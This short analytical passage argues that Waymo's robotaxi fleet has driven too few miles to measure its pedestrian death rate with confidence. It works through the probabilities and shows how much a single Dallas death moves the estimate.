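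Waymo's mileage is still too low to measure its rate of pedestrian deaths. The fleet had passed 100 million miles by July 2025, and at 2 million a week it would have reached about 240 million by November 2026. Human drivers kill about 0.5 pedestrians on average over that distance. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 61% chance of killing no pedestrians, and one three times as dangerous would still have a 23% chance.

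The result depends heavily on whether testers count the Dallas death. If it is the fleet's only pedestrian death, the observed rate is zero when they exclude it and about twice the human average when they include it. The 95% interval for the rate that includes it runs from about a twentieth of the human average to more than eleven times that average.
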